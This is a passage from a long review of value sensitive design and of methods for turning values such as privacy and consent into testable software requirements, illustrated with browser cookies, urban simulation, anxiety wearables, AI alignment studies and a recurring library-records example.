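The team then used the criteria to audit Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, the main browsers of the day, in each version from 1995 to 1999. Both had improved. Cookies had become more visible, users had more ways to accept or refuse them, and they could look at what a cookie contained. But several problems remained in 1999:

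- The browsers told users some things about cookies, but not what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring, so they failed on disclosure.
- Internet Explorer users who didn't want third-party cookies had to decline them one at a time.
- Both browsers still accepted all cookies by default and didn't tell new users about it, exactly as in 1995.
- The browsers could alert users when a site wanted to store a cookie, but not when it wanted to use one, or for what purpose.

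A questionnaire about basic values would not have revealed any of this. Someone might rank self-direction highest and still use a browser that accepts every cookie by default, because the default depends on the browser's design rather than the user's values. The team could find the problem only by checking the software against a definition of consent.

Next, the team added three mechanisms to the open-source Mozilla browser. The first was a sidebar that kept users peripherally aware of cookies while they browsed. Whenever a site set a cookie, a new entry appeared in the sidebar, red for a third-party cookie and green for any other. The second mechanism offered information about that cookie, and about cookies in general, when it became relevant. The third was a tool for managing the cookie, which users could open by clicking its entry instead of searching through menus.

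When the researchers tested early versions, they found that supporting consent could make the browser tiresome to use. They therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, which requires the browser to meet the other five without pulling users away from what they are doing. They worried that people who faced constant questions about trivial cookies might be numb by the time an important one came along. They also worried that if the questions became an intolerable nuisance, people would accept or decline everything by rote.

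The sixth criterion is probably the project's most useful result. The team started from an account of consent in research ethics, where a participant might sign one form, and found that it needed changes for a setting where the same person faces dozens of requests a day. Testing changed the definition of consent as well as the browser's design. But Friedman and colleagues present the project as a proof of concept and give no figures showing that people with the new browser made better decisions about cookies.

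### UrbanSim and values that people dispute

Unlike the cookie researchers, Paul Waddell, Alan Borning and their colleagues could not choose one value and pursue it with UrbanSim, a program that forecasts how a city will develop over twenty years or more under different policies, such as a new railway or a limit on building outside the town. People who take part in planning disagree about what they want. Some care most about affordable housing or open space, others about short commutes, property rights or room for businesses to expand.

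Borning and colleagues handled this by separating the values they would build in from those they would leave for others to argue about. They committed themselves to fairness, accountability and support for democracy, so the program was not to favour one means of transport over another or rule out anyone's priorities in advance. Users choose from a large collection of indicators, such as the acres of rural land that become urban each year, and compare policies by the ones that matter to them.

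The commitments affected the engineering. Some residents cared a great deal about walkable neighbourhoods, and simulating walking requires a finer map than simulating driving. Leaving walking out would have been easier, but it would have favoured cars and ignored something many people wanted to ask about. According to Friedman and Hendry, the designers themselves leaned towards environmental sustainability, so to guard against this bias the team adopted principles and a scheme of priorities for deciding what to work on.

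The library could divide its values in the same way, for example by keeping loans confidential for everyone and letting each reader decide how much weight local authors get. Somebody still has to decide which values are fixed, and that is often what people are arguing about. A parent who thinks the library should tell parents what their children borrow will not see confidentiality as neutral.

### Methods that a team can use

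*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes fourteen techniques for the empirical work that researchers either invented or heavily adapted for studying values in technology. Four of them would suit the library.

**Value scenarios** are short stories about a technology in use. Ordinary design scenarios follow one user through one task, while value scenarios also cover indirect stakeholders and the effects of widespread use over years. Alexei Czeskis and colleagues wrote roughly twenty before studying phone apps that let parents monitor teenagers. In one, a colleague tells a widowed father that any parent who doesn't monitor is negligent, and the father secretly installs such an app on his son's phone. He finds nothing wrong, but he learns things about his son's best friend that the friend's parents probably don't know. Then the son catches him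 looking, and their relationship never fully recovers. A library could write a scenario in which most parents in town check their teenagers' loans, and the teenagers start borrowing on each other's cards or stop borrowing.

Stakeholders can write the stories too. Jill Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people how a mobile phone could help keep someone like them safe, and some of the answers were ones a designer would probably not have thought of. One young woman wrote that a hitchhiker who holds a phone to her ear is less likely to attract a dangerous driver. This would work even if the phone were broken. A young man doubted that phones help, because someone who calls the police about a crime may be beaten later for informing.

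**Value-oriented semi-structured interviews** use prepared questions but leave room to follow up on the answers. The interviewer typically starts by asking whether it is all right or not all right for a system to do a certain thing, and then asks "Why?" Friedman and colleagues give the example of an older person who objects to video monitoring at home. Asked why, the person says the family may know that there are visitors, but not who they are. Asked why again, the person explains that one might be a new friend, which is none of the family's business. After two questions, the designer has found a conflict, the reason for it and a possible feature that would report visits without identifying the visitors. Friedman and colleagues advise against relying on questions such as "What is trust?", which work less well than concrete cases because people often can't put into words ideas that they use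 every day.

**Scalable information dimensions** are sets of questions in which one quantity changes step by step. Sean Munson and colleagues asked people how comfortable they would be with others searching public records by state, then by city, postcode, neighbourhood, home address and name. The library could ask readers whether staff may see the number of health books borrowed last year by the whole town, then by one street, by one household and by one person. The point where most people start to object is close to a requirement, because a programmer can set the reports to stop there.

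**Value-oriented coding manuals** help researchers analyse what people have said. Each category has a label, a definition and up to three sample answers, so that different readers can sort the same interviews in the same way. The manual for the plaza camera study ran to 36 pages. Its "property" category covered both the argument that the university could film the plaza because it owned the land and the argument that people own their image. These categories are the closest thing in VSD to the labels a programmer needs, but each team builds them partly from its own data, so they may not fit the next project.

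The survey also covers sketches, mock-ups and a technique called value dams and flows, in which designers drop any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose. Designers can also use a pack of 32 "Envisioning Cards" with prompts about stakeholders, time, values and widespread use. According to *About VSD*, a summary by the VSD Lab, people in East Africa have used the cards to help design national health care systems.

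### Algorithms and AI products

A recommendation algorithm is harder to discuss with stakeholders than a sidebar of cookies, because its behaviour depends on data and formulas that most people never see. In *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (2018), Haiyi Zhu and colleagues proposed involving stakeholders early, while designers are still choosing the algorithm's goals. They criticised the usual practice of training a system on large amounts of past data because developers may never talk to the people the system affects, and because the data contain past human judgements but no information about how people would like things to change. In the library's case, an algorithm trained on old loans will learn what readers borrowed, including whatever they borrowed only because the old system suggested it.

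Zhu and colleagues tried their approach on Wikipedia with an algorithm that helped WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who edit articles on a common topic, find new members. They judged the algorithm by its accuracy, its acceptability to the volunteers, and its broader effects. Accuracy alone would have been a poor guide, since an algorithm could correctly identify promising newcomers and still annoy the people involved.

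In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) applied VSD's list of values to the system prompts of AI chatbots, the standing instructions that a company gives a language model and that take precedence over what the user types. They collected 1,309 prompts, sorted their contents into seven topics, such as safety rules and communication style, and showed examples to 109 users of AI systems. For each of three topics, participants chose up to five of VSD's thirteen values as the most important. The most common choices were privacy, freedom from bias, human welfare and accountability, each chosen by more than half of the participants.

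Three of those four are missing from Schwartz's list, but this is limited evidence that designers need VSD's list, because participants could choose only from the thirteen values on the screen. If the researchers had offered Schwartz's nineteen, security might well have come first. They also surveyed only users, most of whom used AI at least several times a week, so the survey left out people whom chatbots affect in other ways.

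The answers about control are more useful to a designer. Most participants (89 per cent) wanted to know at least something about the system prompt, even though 73 per cent accepted that publishing prompts carries security risks. While 79 per cent wanted some influence over the prompt, only 8 per cent wanted to edit it freely. More preferred to set preferences or choose among ready-made options. A company could build these controls, but probably would not have guessed that users wanted them just from knowing that users value autonomy.

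### How many projects go all the way

The cookie project went from a definition to working software and back again. In *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) looked for other projects that did the same. They searched four large collections of academic papers and the VSD Lab's website for work published between 1996 and 2016, found 229 contributions, and obtained 219 of them.

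| Papers | What they contain |
|---|---|
| 106 | Work in related fields, with none of the three investigations |
| 63 | Discussion of what particular values mean, and nothing further |
| 22 | Contributions to individual VSD techniques |
| 11 | Proposals to extend VSD |
| 17 | Development of a technology using all three investigations |

The 17 complete projects are about 8 per cent of the papers. That figure makes VSD look worse than it should, since many of the other papers are about theory or method and were not meant to produce a technology. Without the 106 papers from related fields, the share is 15 per cent. Companies may also use the method without publishing anything. Still, 63 papers stop at the meaning of a value and only 17 reach a design, which is a poor ratio for a design method.

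The 17 projects were uneven. Only four, including the cookie project, reported going back and forth between the investigations. Only three described a repeatable way of identifying stakeholders, and many of the rest worked with broad groups, which makes it easy to overlook someone. Eleven described their empirical methods well enough for another team to reproduce them. All 17 came up with technical measures, but in 11 the researchers mostly matched values to features they already knew, such as encryption for security. Seven recognised that values might conflict, but only one of these used a structured method to deal with it.

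Winkler and Spiekermann call the shortage of iteration "alarming", but they counted only what researchers reported, and a short conference paper may leave out rounds of revision. The missing descriptions are more serious, because a reader who can't tell how a team got from interviews to a list of values can't check whether those values came from the stakeholders or the team.

Anne Gerdes and Tove Faber Frandsen reviewed almost three decades of VSD in 2023, focusing on the technical investigations. *The Need for Deployment Norms in Value Sensitive Data-Sharing Infrastructures* (Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues, 2026) cites their conclusion that researchers carry out these investigations in very different ways and that the methods need further development. Van de Wal and colleagues are concerned with government databases, such as ones that combine transport and environmental records to run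 a low-emission zone. They think VSD helps officials see which values are at stake but doesn't give them a procedure for deciding whether to switch the system on.

In 2009, Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues similarly criticised VSD for giving too little direction about method. Friedman and Hendry reply that they are reluctant to prescribe methods because the right one depends on the project and its stage, and that any sound social science method will do if the team chooses it well. Their book describes 17 methods developed or adapted for VSD, three more than the survey. They add that a team can begin with something other than the conceptual investigation, as some projects have done with interviews or existing technology.

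This is a fair answer to someone who wants a fixed procedure, since a phone app for homeless teenagers and a simulation of a city probably need different methods. But it doesn't answer the complaint about reporting, because a team can choose its methods freely and still report what it did.

Friedman and Hendry answer the charge that VSD lacks an ethical theory by saying that each team can bring its own, and they point to projects based on the ethics of care and just war theory. In the survey, Friedman and colleagues take "progress, not perfection" as a motto. They would like human values to become a standard for judging systems, alongside reliability, efficiency and correctness, so that people could call a system poor and its designers negligent for ignoring them. They argue that nobody expects perfect reliability either, only a commitment to working on it. The comparison is reasonable up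 to a point, but engineers can count crashes to see whether a new version has fewer, while a library redesigning its account page has no such count for privacy unless it decides beforehand what to measure.

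## The case for translating general values into specific requirements

Van de Poel and others who focus on translating values into requirements think a general list of values is a reasonable starting point. They argue that the people a system affects must then explain what each value means in their setting, and that designers should record every step from that meaning to a testable feature. A library using this approach would have to decide how to measure privacy before it redesigned its account page.

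People who hold the same general value can disagree about what it requires in a particular case. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) consider Schwartz's theory a good starting point for AI systems but find his values too abstract to link directly to behaviour. In their example, a factory brings jobs to a region but also pollutes it. One person supports the factory because jobs benefit the community, while another opposes it because the pollution harms the community. Both argue from self-transcendence, so a program given only their value priorities couldn't predict which side either would take.

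### The value hierarchy

Van de Poel's value hierarchy has values at the top, norms below them and design requirements at the bottom, and a team can divide any of these levels further. The team moves down the hierarchy by *specifying* a value, which means adding detail about the setting. Each item exists *for the sake of* the one above it. In the hen cage, the floor area exists for the sake of living space, and the living space for the sake of welfare.

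Requirements do not follow from values by deduction. Anyone who accepts the premises of a valid deduction has to accept its conclusion, but a person can care deeply about hens and still reject the cage specified for their welfare. Van de Poel therefore sets looser conditions. A norm should be both an appropriate and a sufficient response to the value. Clean straw, for example, would be an appropriate response to the welfare of hens but hardly a sufficient one. A requirement should be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what it aims at and what people must do.

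Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, list four things that "for the sake of" can mean. The library could have an example of each:

- The lower item is a means to the higher one, as erasing card numbers is a means to keeping loans confidential.
- The lower item is a goal that contributes to the higher one. Training all staff in confidentiality by the summer would be such a goal.
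- The lower item makes the higher one possible without contributing to it directly. A notice about how long the library keeps its records protects nobody, but readers need that information before they can object.
- The lower item removes an obstacle. If overdue notices stop naming the book, readers have one less reason to avoid borrowing it.

A team can find weak links by asking which of these it relies on. For instance, the notice is of little use if readers have no way to object.

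A team can also work upwards from an existing system to values by asking what each feature is for. The library's log keeps the checkout date of every loan. If nobody can name a purpose for keeping that date after the book is returned, the library can delete it. This reasoning is mostly philosophical, whereas working down from values to requirements takes knowledge of the setting, such as how lending desks operate.

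A team has to decide what a value means before specifying it. Van de Poel calls this conceptualisation and considers it largely independent of context. Besides privacy as secrecy and as control, he describes privacy as "contextual integrity", a conception from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. On this view, information should go only where people consider it appropriate. Most people consider it appropriate to share medical data with their doctor but not with their employer. Designers of a health app who took this view would have to establish the norms for sharing data first and then build them into the app.

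Delft Design for Values (2018) argued in a commentary that van de Poel undervalued conceptualisation in his original 2013 paper. Teams can easily skip this step because everyone may assume they mean the same thing by "privacy". In *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) think politicians and engineers often overlook how much the requirements depend on conceptualisation.

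### From privacy to a rule that a program can test

The table follows one line of a possible hierarchy for the library, with the judgement that somebody had to make at each step.

| Level | What the library writes | What somebody had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Whether privacy is at stake in the log at all |
| Conception | Secrecy: other people should not know what a reader borrows | Why secrecy, when control or contextual integrity would also do |
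| Norm | The library keeps no link between a reader and a book for longer than it needs | What counts as a need, and whether this norm is sufficient |
| Requirement | The system erases the card number from a loan record within 30 days of the book's return | Why 30 days and not 14 or 90 |
| Test | A nightly search finds no card number on any loan that ended more than 30 days ago | Whether to search the backups and the recommender's own files too |

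A computer can run the search, but people made every decision that led to it. One of those decisions, the number of days, can reflect a value other than privacy. Suppose staff need two weeks after a book's return to settle disputes about damage. That would justify keeping the card number for 14 days. The other 16 days are included because the recommendations get worse without recent loans. They serve the librarian's wish to bring readers back, although the hierarchy lists them under privacy.

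The norm also fails the sufficiency check because it does nothing about a parent who opens the teenager's account, so the library needs at least one more norm. In their own example, Aizenberg and van den Hoven likewise divide privacy into informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. They translate consent into a requirement that people actively opt in, and confidentiality into a requirement for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them.

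Some requirements concern people rather than software. Aizenberg and van den Hoven discuss a university that wants an algorithm to advise students on which courses to take. The algorithm could match courses to grades and specialisms, but a human counsellor also helps students discover interests outside their comfort zone and supports them when they are anxious. A team that wrote requirements only for the matching would lose this help and support without noticing. Aizenberg and van den Hoven suggest asking both what an activity produces and what it does for the relationship between the people involved before deciding how much of it to automate.

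Values hierarchies also go out of date when new technology changes what a value means. Van de Poel notes that safety means something quite different for a ship made of plastics and composites than for a steel one. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, changed how people understood privacy. People felt that the wearer was intruding on them even when the device wasn't recording, so designers who had considered only the privacy of information had to consider physical space as well.

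### Software projects that start from Schwartz's list

Several researchers in software engineering have used Schwartz's values for the top of the hierarchy and asked stakeholders for the rest. *A Case for Human Values in Software Engineering* (Whittle, Ferrario and colleagues, 2019) argues that a universal definition of each value is probably impossible and not even desirable. It recommends that a project team discuss Schwartz's list with stakeholders, choose the values that fit, and reword them if other terms mean more to the stakeholders. The team then writes a "values portrait", a structured note on what each chosen value means in the project, and extracts requirements from it.

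They developed this approach in projects with charities and other not-for-profit groups. One project, Clasp, involved about fifty autistic adults, their carers and their families in work on technology for social anxiety. Many autistic people calm themselves with repetitive movements, such as pulling on a bracelet, and a sensor in the object could show when they were anxious. Participants wanted to share this information but feared embarrassment on social media. In the portrait, the value of reputation became "it won't embarrass me". The team then chose Diaspora over the well-known social networks. On Diaspora, independent servers hold the data and users can invent an identity.

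The participants' phrase serves as a norm here. It is narrower than "reputation" but still broad enough to rule out several designs. The team also included reasons in its written requirements. For example, users had to be able to view and change the data the system collected, to help them feel in control when reacting to stress. A programmer who joins later and wants to remove the feature can see what would be lost.

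Whittle and colleagues found that teams could keep their usual way of working, with small changes. They gave one team member the role of "critical friend", who objected when a design decision threatened an agreed value. These objections sometimes led the team to change course. They describe their work as exploratory. They chose partners who already had clear ideas about their values, so a company whose managers and customers disagree about values would be a harder test.

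The same group's work on its next anxiety device, the Snap wristband, shows the translation in more detail. In *Values-First SE*, Ferrario, Simm and colleagues describe how two team members matched users' requirements for Clasp, and the team's own working principles, to Schwartz's values by hand. The users' requirements fell under self-enhancement and conservation, and the team's principles under self-transcendence and openness to change, which are on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle of values.

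The team spent four weeks working out six qualities that the new device should have. Three came from what users wanted:

- Users interact with the device on purpose, so it does more than sense them passively.
- Users can adapt it to their own needs.
- Users own their data and can see what the device collects.

The team wanted the device to work with other services, to have parts that anyone could add or remove, and to be reusable for other purposes. The researchers then checked wearable devices already on sale against the six qualities. Fitbit's trackers failed on data, for example, because users had to send their readings to the company's servers and got back only the company's interpretation. None was suitable, so the team made its own device, a crocheted wristband with an £11 microcontroller that recorded when the wearer stretched the band. The data stayed on the band until the wearer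 agreed to share them.

Five people wore Snap for three weeks, four of them autistic and one with an anxiety condition. Stretching the band was an ambiguous signal, because people also fiddled with it when they were calm or caught it while putting on a jumper. One participant suggested a button, since nobody clicks a button by accident. The team had written down transparency about data as one of the six qualities, designed for it and given users control over sharing, yet two of the five participants were surprised to learn that the band could transfer data wirelessly.

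Ferrario and colleagues did not compare Snap with a device from a team that had no map of values, so the project can't show that the map improved the result. It did make the team examine its own values. The researchers had turned to Schwartz after noticing, during an earlier project with homeless people, that their own enthusiasm for novelty and competition did not match what their partners needed. They said they preferred his list to VSD for this purpose because VSD is a method, not a list they could use in the same way everywhere. Its values are also based on theory, while Schwartz's are based on surveys, and it emphasises ethical values, but they wanted to record all values before judging any.

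In *Applying Human Values Theory to Software Engineering Practice*, Ferrario and Winter (2023) later took the approach to an industry partner, where they worked with 27 software practitioners for a month. They used two tools: a sorting exercise adapted from psychologists' instruments, and a values-based version of the "retrospective", a meeting in which software teams review their recent work.

Hussain, Shahin and colleagues (2021), in *How Can Human Values Be Addressed in Agile Methods?*, spent twelve months with the IT unit of a large public organisation to find where its normal routine could address values. The unit used a popular method for coordinating many small teams that release software in short cycles. The researchers proposed changes to existing documents, meetings and roles, and some new ones, including a "values champion" and a regular conversation about values. They noted that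 VSD was not yet established in day-to-day software development. Programmers who work from a list of the fortnight's tasks won't be influenced by a value hierarchy that stays in a researcher's report, so deciding which meetings should cover values may matter as much as choosing a theory.

### Which values software researchers study

Teams can reuse requirements when other people have already translated a value into them. *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications* (Perera, Mougouei and colleagues, 2019) classified 1,350 papers from two leading conferences and two leading journals between 2015 and 2018 to see which values have been translated. Two of seven raters read the title, abstract and keywords of each paper and counted it as relevant if its main contribution was to define, refine, measure, deliver or validate a value in software.

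| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| Not directly relevant to any value | 1,105 |
| Directly relevant | 216 |
| Raters could not agree | 29 |

The relevant papers made up 16 per cent of the total. The raters agreed on a category for 195 of them, and 80 of those were in the security category. They found no papers in the categories of tradition, stimulation and hedonism. Of the 58 specific values on the version of Schwartz's list they used, 35 had no papers. The most common specific values were helpfulness, privacy and protecting the environment.

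Some of those 35 values may be less neglected than they look, because the raters agreed on a specific value for only 115 of the 216 relevant papers. Abstracts also leave things out. Still, a team designing for tradition would have found little to copy in these venues, compared with dozens of papers on security.

The raters also disagreed with Schwartz about privacy. The list that Perera and colleagues used has privacy as a specific value under self-direction, but the raters put 12 privacy papers under security. Most of the raters were software engineers, who may think of privacy mainly as keeping intruders out. Schwartz's classification suits the teenager who wants to read without anyone watching. An engineer who treats the privacy of the library's log as a security matter may encrypt the log well and still let every member of staff read it.

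### Changing the list for AI systems

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) had a different difficulty in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a review of 411 papers on aligning AI with people, most of them from 2019 to early 2024. They tried to place every value in these papers under one of Schwartz's ten types, but some did not fit, so they added two types. "Usability" covers qualities such as accessibility and adaptability, and "human-likeness" covers transparency, autonomy and awareness. Together they form a fifth higher-order group, for what people want from AI as a tool.

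The additions are practical, but like VSD's list, they mix qualities of a tool with goals in life. Autonomy also fits oddly under human-likeness, since self-direction already covers a person's wish to act independently. Shen and colleagues took the new types from papers rather than survey answers, so the types don't let a designer predict conflicts as Schwartz's correlations do.

Their table of 69 values also marks those that none of the papers examined, including health, family security, loyalty, preserving one's public image and protecting the environment. Yet protecting the environment was among the most common values in Perera and colleagues' software papers. A list based on the alignment literature alone would omit all of these values, which is a good reason to keep a general list at the top of the hierarchy.

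Some of the same researchers went on to write *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), which asked 112 people in seven countries which of Schwartz's values an AI assistant should follow. Each person rated 56 values for one of four uses of AI: healthcare, education, writing with others, and decisions about public funding. The ratings varied with the use and the country. This supports the view that a list of values needs local interpretation, but only weakly, because each of the 28 combinations of country and use had an average of four people.

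*Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) keeps Schwartz's circle but replaces most of the values in it with values collected from AI ethics documents. It arranges them along two dimensions. One runs from "conservation" (privacy, security and performance) to "openness" (transparency and explainability). The other runs from "universalism", which includes fairness and the public interest, to "individual empowerment", which covers people's means of contesting decisions about them. Privacy is next to security because both protect sensitive information, and opposite explainability because explaining a decision may reveal data.

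The list gives criteria for each value and, for each criterion, the evidence an assessor can look for. This structure is close to van de Poel's three levels. Privacy has six criteria: consent, data protection, control over processing, and the rights to correct, erase and see one's data. The evidence includes a written declaration of consent and a statement of how long the organisation keeps the data. The list would help with the library's draft hierarchy, which has a 30-day limit but no requirement to tell readers about it.

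The circle Yurrita and colleagues drew deserves less trust than their criteria, because they placed the values by reasoning about documents, whereas Schwartz based his circle on the answers of thousands of people. The names they borrowed from Schwartz are also misleading. They use openness to mean public access to the workings of a system, but Schwartz's openness to change is a person's interest in new ideas and experiences, and someone who scores high on it may not want explainable software.

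### Definitions for each setting and each user

Another approach is to derive the list of values from the setting. Liscio and colleagues' Axies method, one of several that Tzeng and Dignum discuss, uses text data to identify values specific to a context. Applied to the library, it might start with readers' written comments about the log and produce a short list such as "reading unobserved", "being able to find good books" and "keeping children safe". These values are easier to turn into norms than self-direction or security, but they are harder to compare with another project's list, and people who never write to the library would have no influence on them.

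Liscio and colleagues distinguish three tasks: identifying the values, estimating how much each matters to a person, and combining the estimates for a group. A team that takes Schwartz's list and questionnaire as given starts with the second task. Axies deals with the first, where a designer working in an unfamiliar setting is most likely to make mistakes.

Osman and d'Inverno have proposed a computational model of values in which general values break down into properties that a program can check in a given context. For the library's loans, privacy might become the property that no record older than 30 days contains a card number, which a program could check on any night. For an online reading group whose members share what they read with one another, privacy would need other properties, perhaps that nobody outside the group can see the list. The model is like a value hierarchy that a machine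 can read, so a system could use it to make decisions after the design is finished, though people still have to choose the properties.

Users could choose some of the specific requirements. Bennaceur, Hassett and colleagues (2023) argue in *Values@Runtime* that people understand their values better when they are making real choices than when a designer asks them in advance. They cite Winter and colleagues, who found that people asked about their values during design tend to give general, abstract examples, which reveal the attitudes they profess rather than how they behave. The framework in *Values@Runtime* lets users define and revise their values while using the software.

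The researchers built a shopping app to try the idea. It works in a loop:

1. The user says what a value means. "Locally sourced" may mean the same region to one shopper and the same country to another.
2. The app records what the user buys.
3. It compares the purchases with the stated values, using scores for properties such as packaging and distance travelled.
4. It points out mismatches and suggests other products.
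5. The user ignores the advice, buys something else, or changes the definition.

The last option is the most interesting. Someone who keeps buying wine from the other side of the world may decide that the distance rule was never meant to cover wine. A designer would probably not have thought to ask about this exception, and the user might not have thought of it until the app flagged a purchase.

Designers still do part of the translation. Bennaceur and colleagues chose three kinds of value (sustainability, culture and social good) and selected properties that food products already carried information about. A shopper who cares about something that isn't on any label can't express it in the app. They present the app as a proof of concept and report no results from shoppers. The approach suits choices that mostly affect the person making them, such as how adventurous the library's recommendations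 to a reader should be. The parent and the teenager can't each set their own rule for who sees the teenager's account.

### When two teams start from the same value

Suppose two teams separately design the library's log, and both start from privacy. One takes privacy to mean secrecy and erases card numbers after 30 days. The other takes it to mean control and lets readers keep their whole history, even ten years of it, or delete it at any time. Each design fails the other team's test, because one erases records automatically and the other lets readers keep them for years. Both teams can claim that their norms are appropriate and sufficient, given what they mean by privacy. Van de Poel's hierarchy can be used to record this difference, but not to decide which team is right.

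Expressing a value in numbers doesn't remove the problem. Yurrita and colleagues use the example of a system that accepts or rejects life insurance applications, and they list many measures of fairness, some of which a system can't satisfy at the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that two groups have 100 applicants each, and that 60 in group A and 30 in group B are low-risk. One team requires the system to accept the same share of each group, while another requires it to accept the same share of each group's low-risk applicants.

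| Design | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Same share of each group? | Same share of low-risk applicants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept exactly the low-risk applicants | 60 | 30 | No | Yes (100% and 100%) |
| Accept 45 from each group, lowest risk first | 45 | 45 | Yes | No (75% and 100%) |

A perfectly accurate system fails the first team's test. To pass both tests, the insurer would have to accept more high-risk applicants from group B than from group A, which a third team might call unfair. Yurrita and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the people involved and set no threshold for a good enough result.

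Aizenberg and van den Hoven accept that people may dispute any breakdown of a value, but they defend the hierarchy because it structures such disputes, letting stakeholders object to a particular line and propose another. This is better than arguing about whether the library "respects privacy". Van de Poel distinguishes disagreements about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means and how to specify it. The Secrecy and Control teams disagree about what privacy means. If two librarians on the Secrecy team argue over 14 days or 30, they disagree about specification and could make progress by finding out how long disputes over damaged books take.

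Evidence can also show that a requirement doesn't serve its value, even when the system meets it. Van de Poel recommends checking for this by testing prototypes and monitoring the system after release. He gives the example of a product that uses less energy but, because it is cheaper to run, gets used more and saves no energy overall. The library could check whether teenagers borrow more books on sensitive subjects after the 30-day rule takes effect. If they don't, the system may be passing the rule's nightly test without giving them the privacy they wanted.

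The upward links are still weak, because it is too easy to claim that a feature serves some value. Perera and colleagues had this problem in a pilot study of 49 papers. Raters could connect almost every paper with helpfulness, wisdom or influence, since all research is meant to help somebody or add to knowledge. The researchers solved the problem by ruling out indirect arguments and counting a paper only if the value was its main concern. The library could apply the same rule to every line of its hierarchy. It would then have to stop listing the extra 16 days of storage under privacy and defend them as a way to improve recommendations.

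## Objections from fieldwork and from ethics

A team with a value hierarchy can answer a critic who disputes one of its entries, but some critics object to the whole approach. Fieldworkers and some design theorists think people work out what they value in particular situations, so a list drawn up beforehand will miss some values and distort others. A library that spent a year listening to its readers would have a good answer to that objection, but not to ethicists, who think that even a perfect record of what people value would leave open what a designer ought to build.

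### Values as lived experience

In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche criticized VSD for its lack of direction about method, its classification of values and the order in which it arranges the work. A team that defines values before it starts fieldwork may read those values into whatever people say.

Suppose an interviewer working from a list of values that includes "privacy" asks the fifteen-year-old about the library's log, and the teenager doesn't want a parent to see it. The interviewer writes down "privacy", which isn't false, and the team shortens the storage period. In a longer conversation, the teenager might have explained that the parent is ill and has enough to worry about. This teenager wouldn't mind if the library kept the loan record for ten years, as long as it didn't send an overdue notice showing the title to the house.

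Le Dantec and colleagues illustrated their alternative with three case studies from their fieldwork, including research with homeless people. They used photo elicitation, in which participants photograph their daily lives and then explain the pictures in an interview. The researcher doesn't have to name a value to start the conversation, because the participants have already chosen what to show. The cases show a way to learn about local concerns, but no second team worked from VSD's list in the same places, so nobody can tell how much the list would have missed. VSD has also since incorporated part of the criticism. Woelfer and colleagues, for example, collected stories from homeless young people, who were just as free to choose the subject.

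The objection to the order of work in Value Sensitive Design has outlasted the objection to its method. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* warns that strictly dividing the work into conceptual, empirical and technical parts may suggest that a team can define the key moral values before it knows anything about local needs and practices.

Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, extend the argument to language models. They asked 12 people who used such models as research assistants to keep a diary of moments when a response didn't fit the situation. In four workshops of about three hours, the participants then worked out which values had been at risk and designed ways to respond. The participants mostly experienced these moments as surprising answers, failed tasks or social awkwardness, and less often as violations of an ethical principle. Some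 wanted sliders or maps for adjusting the model, while others thought the right response was sometimes not to use it. The researchers recruited participants through their own academic networks, so the results are weak evidence about users in general.

### Values as hypotheses

A team could replace its list with cameras and diaries and still work in two steps, first finding out what people value and then applying it to the design. In *Values as hypotheses*, JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves (2015) object to this two-step approach. They start from the problem that the same value can be worth supporting in one design and not in another. If the library erases its records of old loans, it protects a reader who fears exposure but removes the only record available to a reader with a failing memory who keeps borrowing the same novel. The library couldn't work out what to do for both readers by defining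 privacy better.

Following the philosopher John Dewey, JafariNaimi and colleagues treat a value as hypothetical until a design action confirms it. They reject both the view that moral values are unchangeable truths and the view that they are only the preferences of individuals and groups. The designer begins by asking what in the situation requires action, and what action it requires. The designer then uses a value as a suggestion about what might help.

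In the library example, teenagers might have stopped borrowing books about health. Somebody suggests that the problem is privacy, so the library removes titles from the account page. If the teenagers come back, the suggestion has some support. If they don't, the staff might learn that the teenagers dread handing the book to a neighbour at the desk and want to avoid being judged, in which case a self-service machine would help them more than any change to the borrowing log.

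This position is more radical than Le Dantec's. JafariNaimi later used the idea to criticise moral algorithms for self-driving cars, which would determine in advance whom a car should hit. Shilton (2018), in *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction*, describes a wider dispute among researchers over whether values are attributes of people, features of technology or elements of practice. Anyone who places them in practice will doubt that a questionnaire can collect them.

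This position is harder to apply in software, because the designer has to set the number of days in a nightly program before anyone has learned anything from the situation. The designer can treat the number as provisional and revise it, but some experiments harm people before they yield a result. For example, if the library tests letting parents see the log and this turns out to be wrong, it can't make a parent forget what they saw.

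### What a list is still good for

A published list of values such as Schwartz's is an easy source of hypotheses. Researchers can use it to raise values that interviews miss, since people leave out what they take for granted and what embarrasses them, and they rarely speak for anyone who is absent.

Some evidence also supports Schwartz, since nearly all the values that local researchers added to his survey grouped with his ten. In the workshops run by Arzberger and colleagues, participants identified values including research integrity and sustainability, and environmental sustainability is on Friedman's list. A designer with that list could have predicted the word "sustainability", but probably not the exchange with the model that made it matter.

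That difference limits what the fieldworkers have shown. They have a strong case that a list doesn't reveal what a value requires in a given place, which is also why van de Poel wants designers to specify values for each setting. Their case that people's motives in one place are unlike those anywhere else is weaker. A team could check for distortion with fairly little work by having one person summarise the interviews without seeing any list and another sort the same interviews under Schwartz's headings. The team should then ask the interviewees about any points where the two disagree.

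JafariNaimi's view is harder to answer with a list, but it also has a gap, because a designer can't confirm a hypothesis without knowing what counts as success. If the library hides the log and the teenagers are happier but their parents are angrier, the staff can observe both reactions and still not know whether the change was right.

### What 94 alignment papers meant by values

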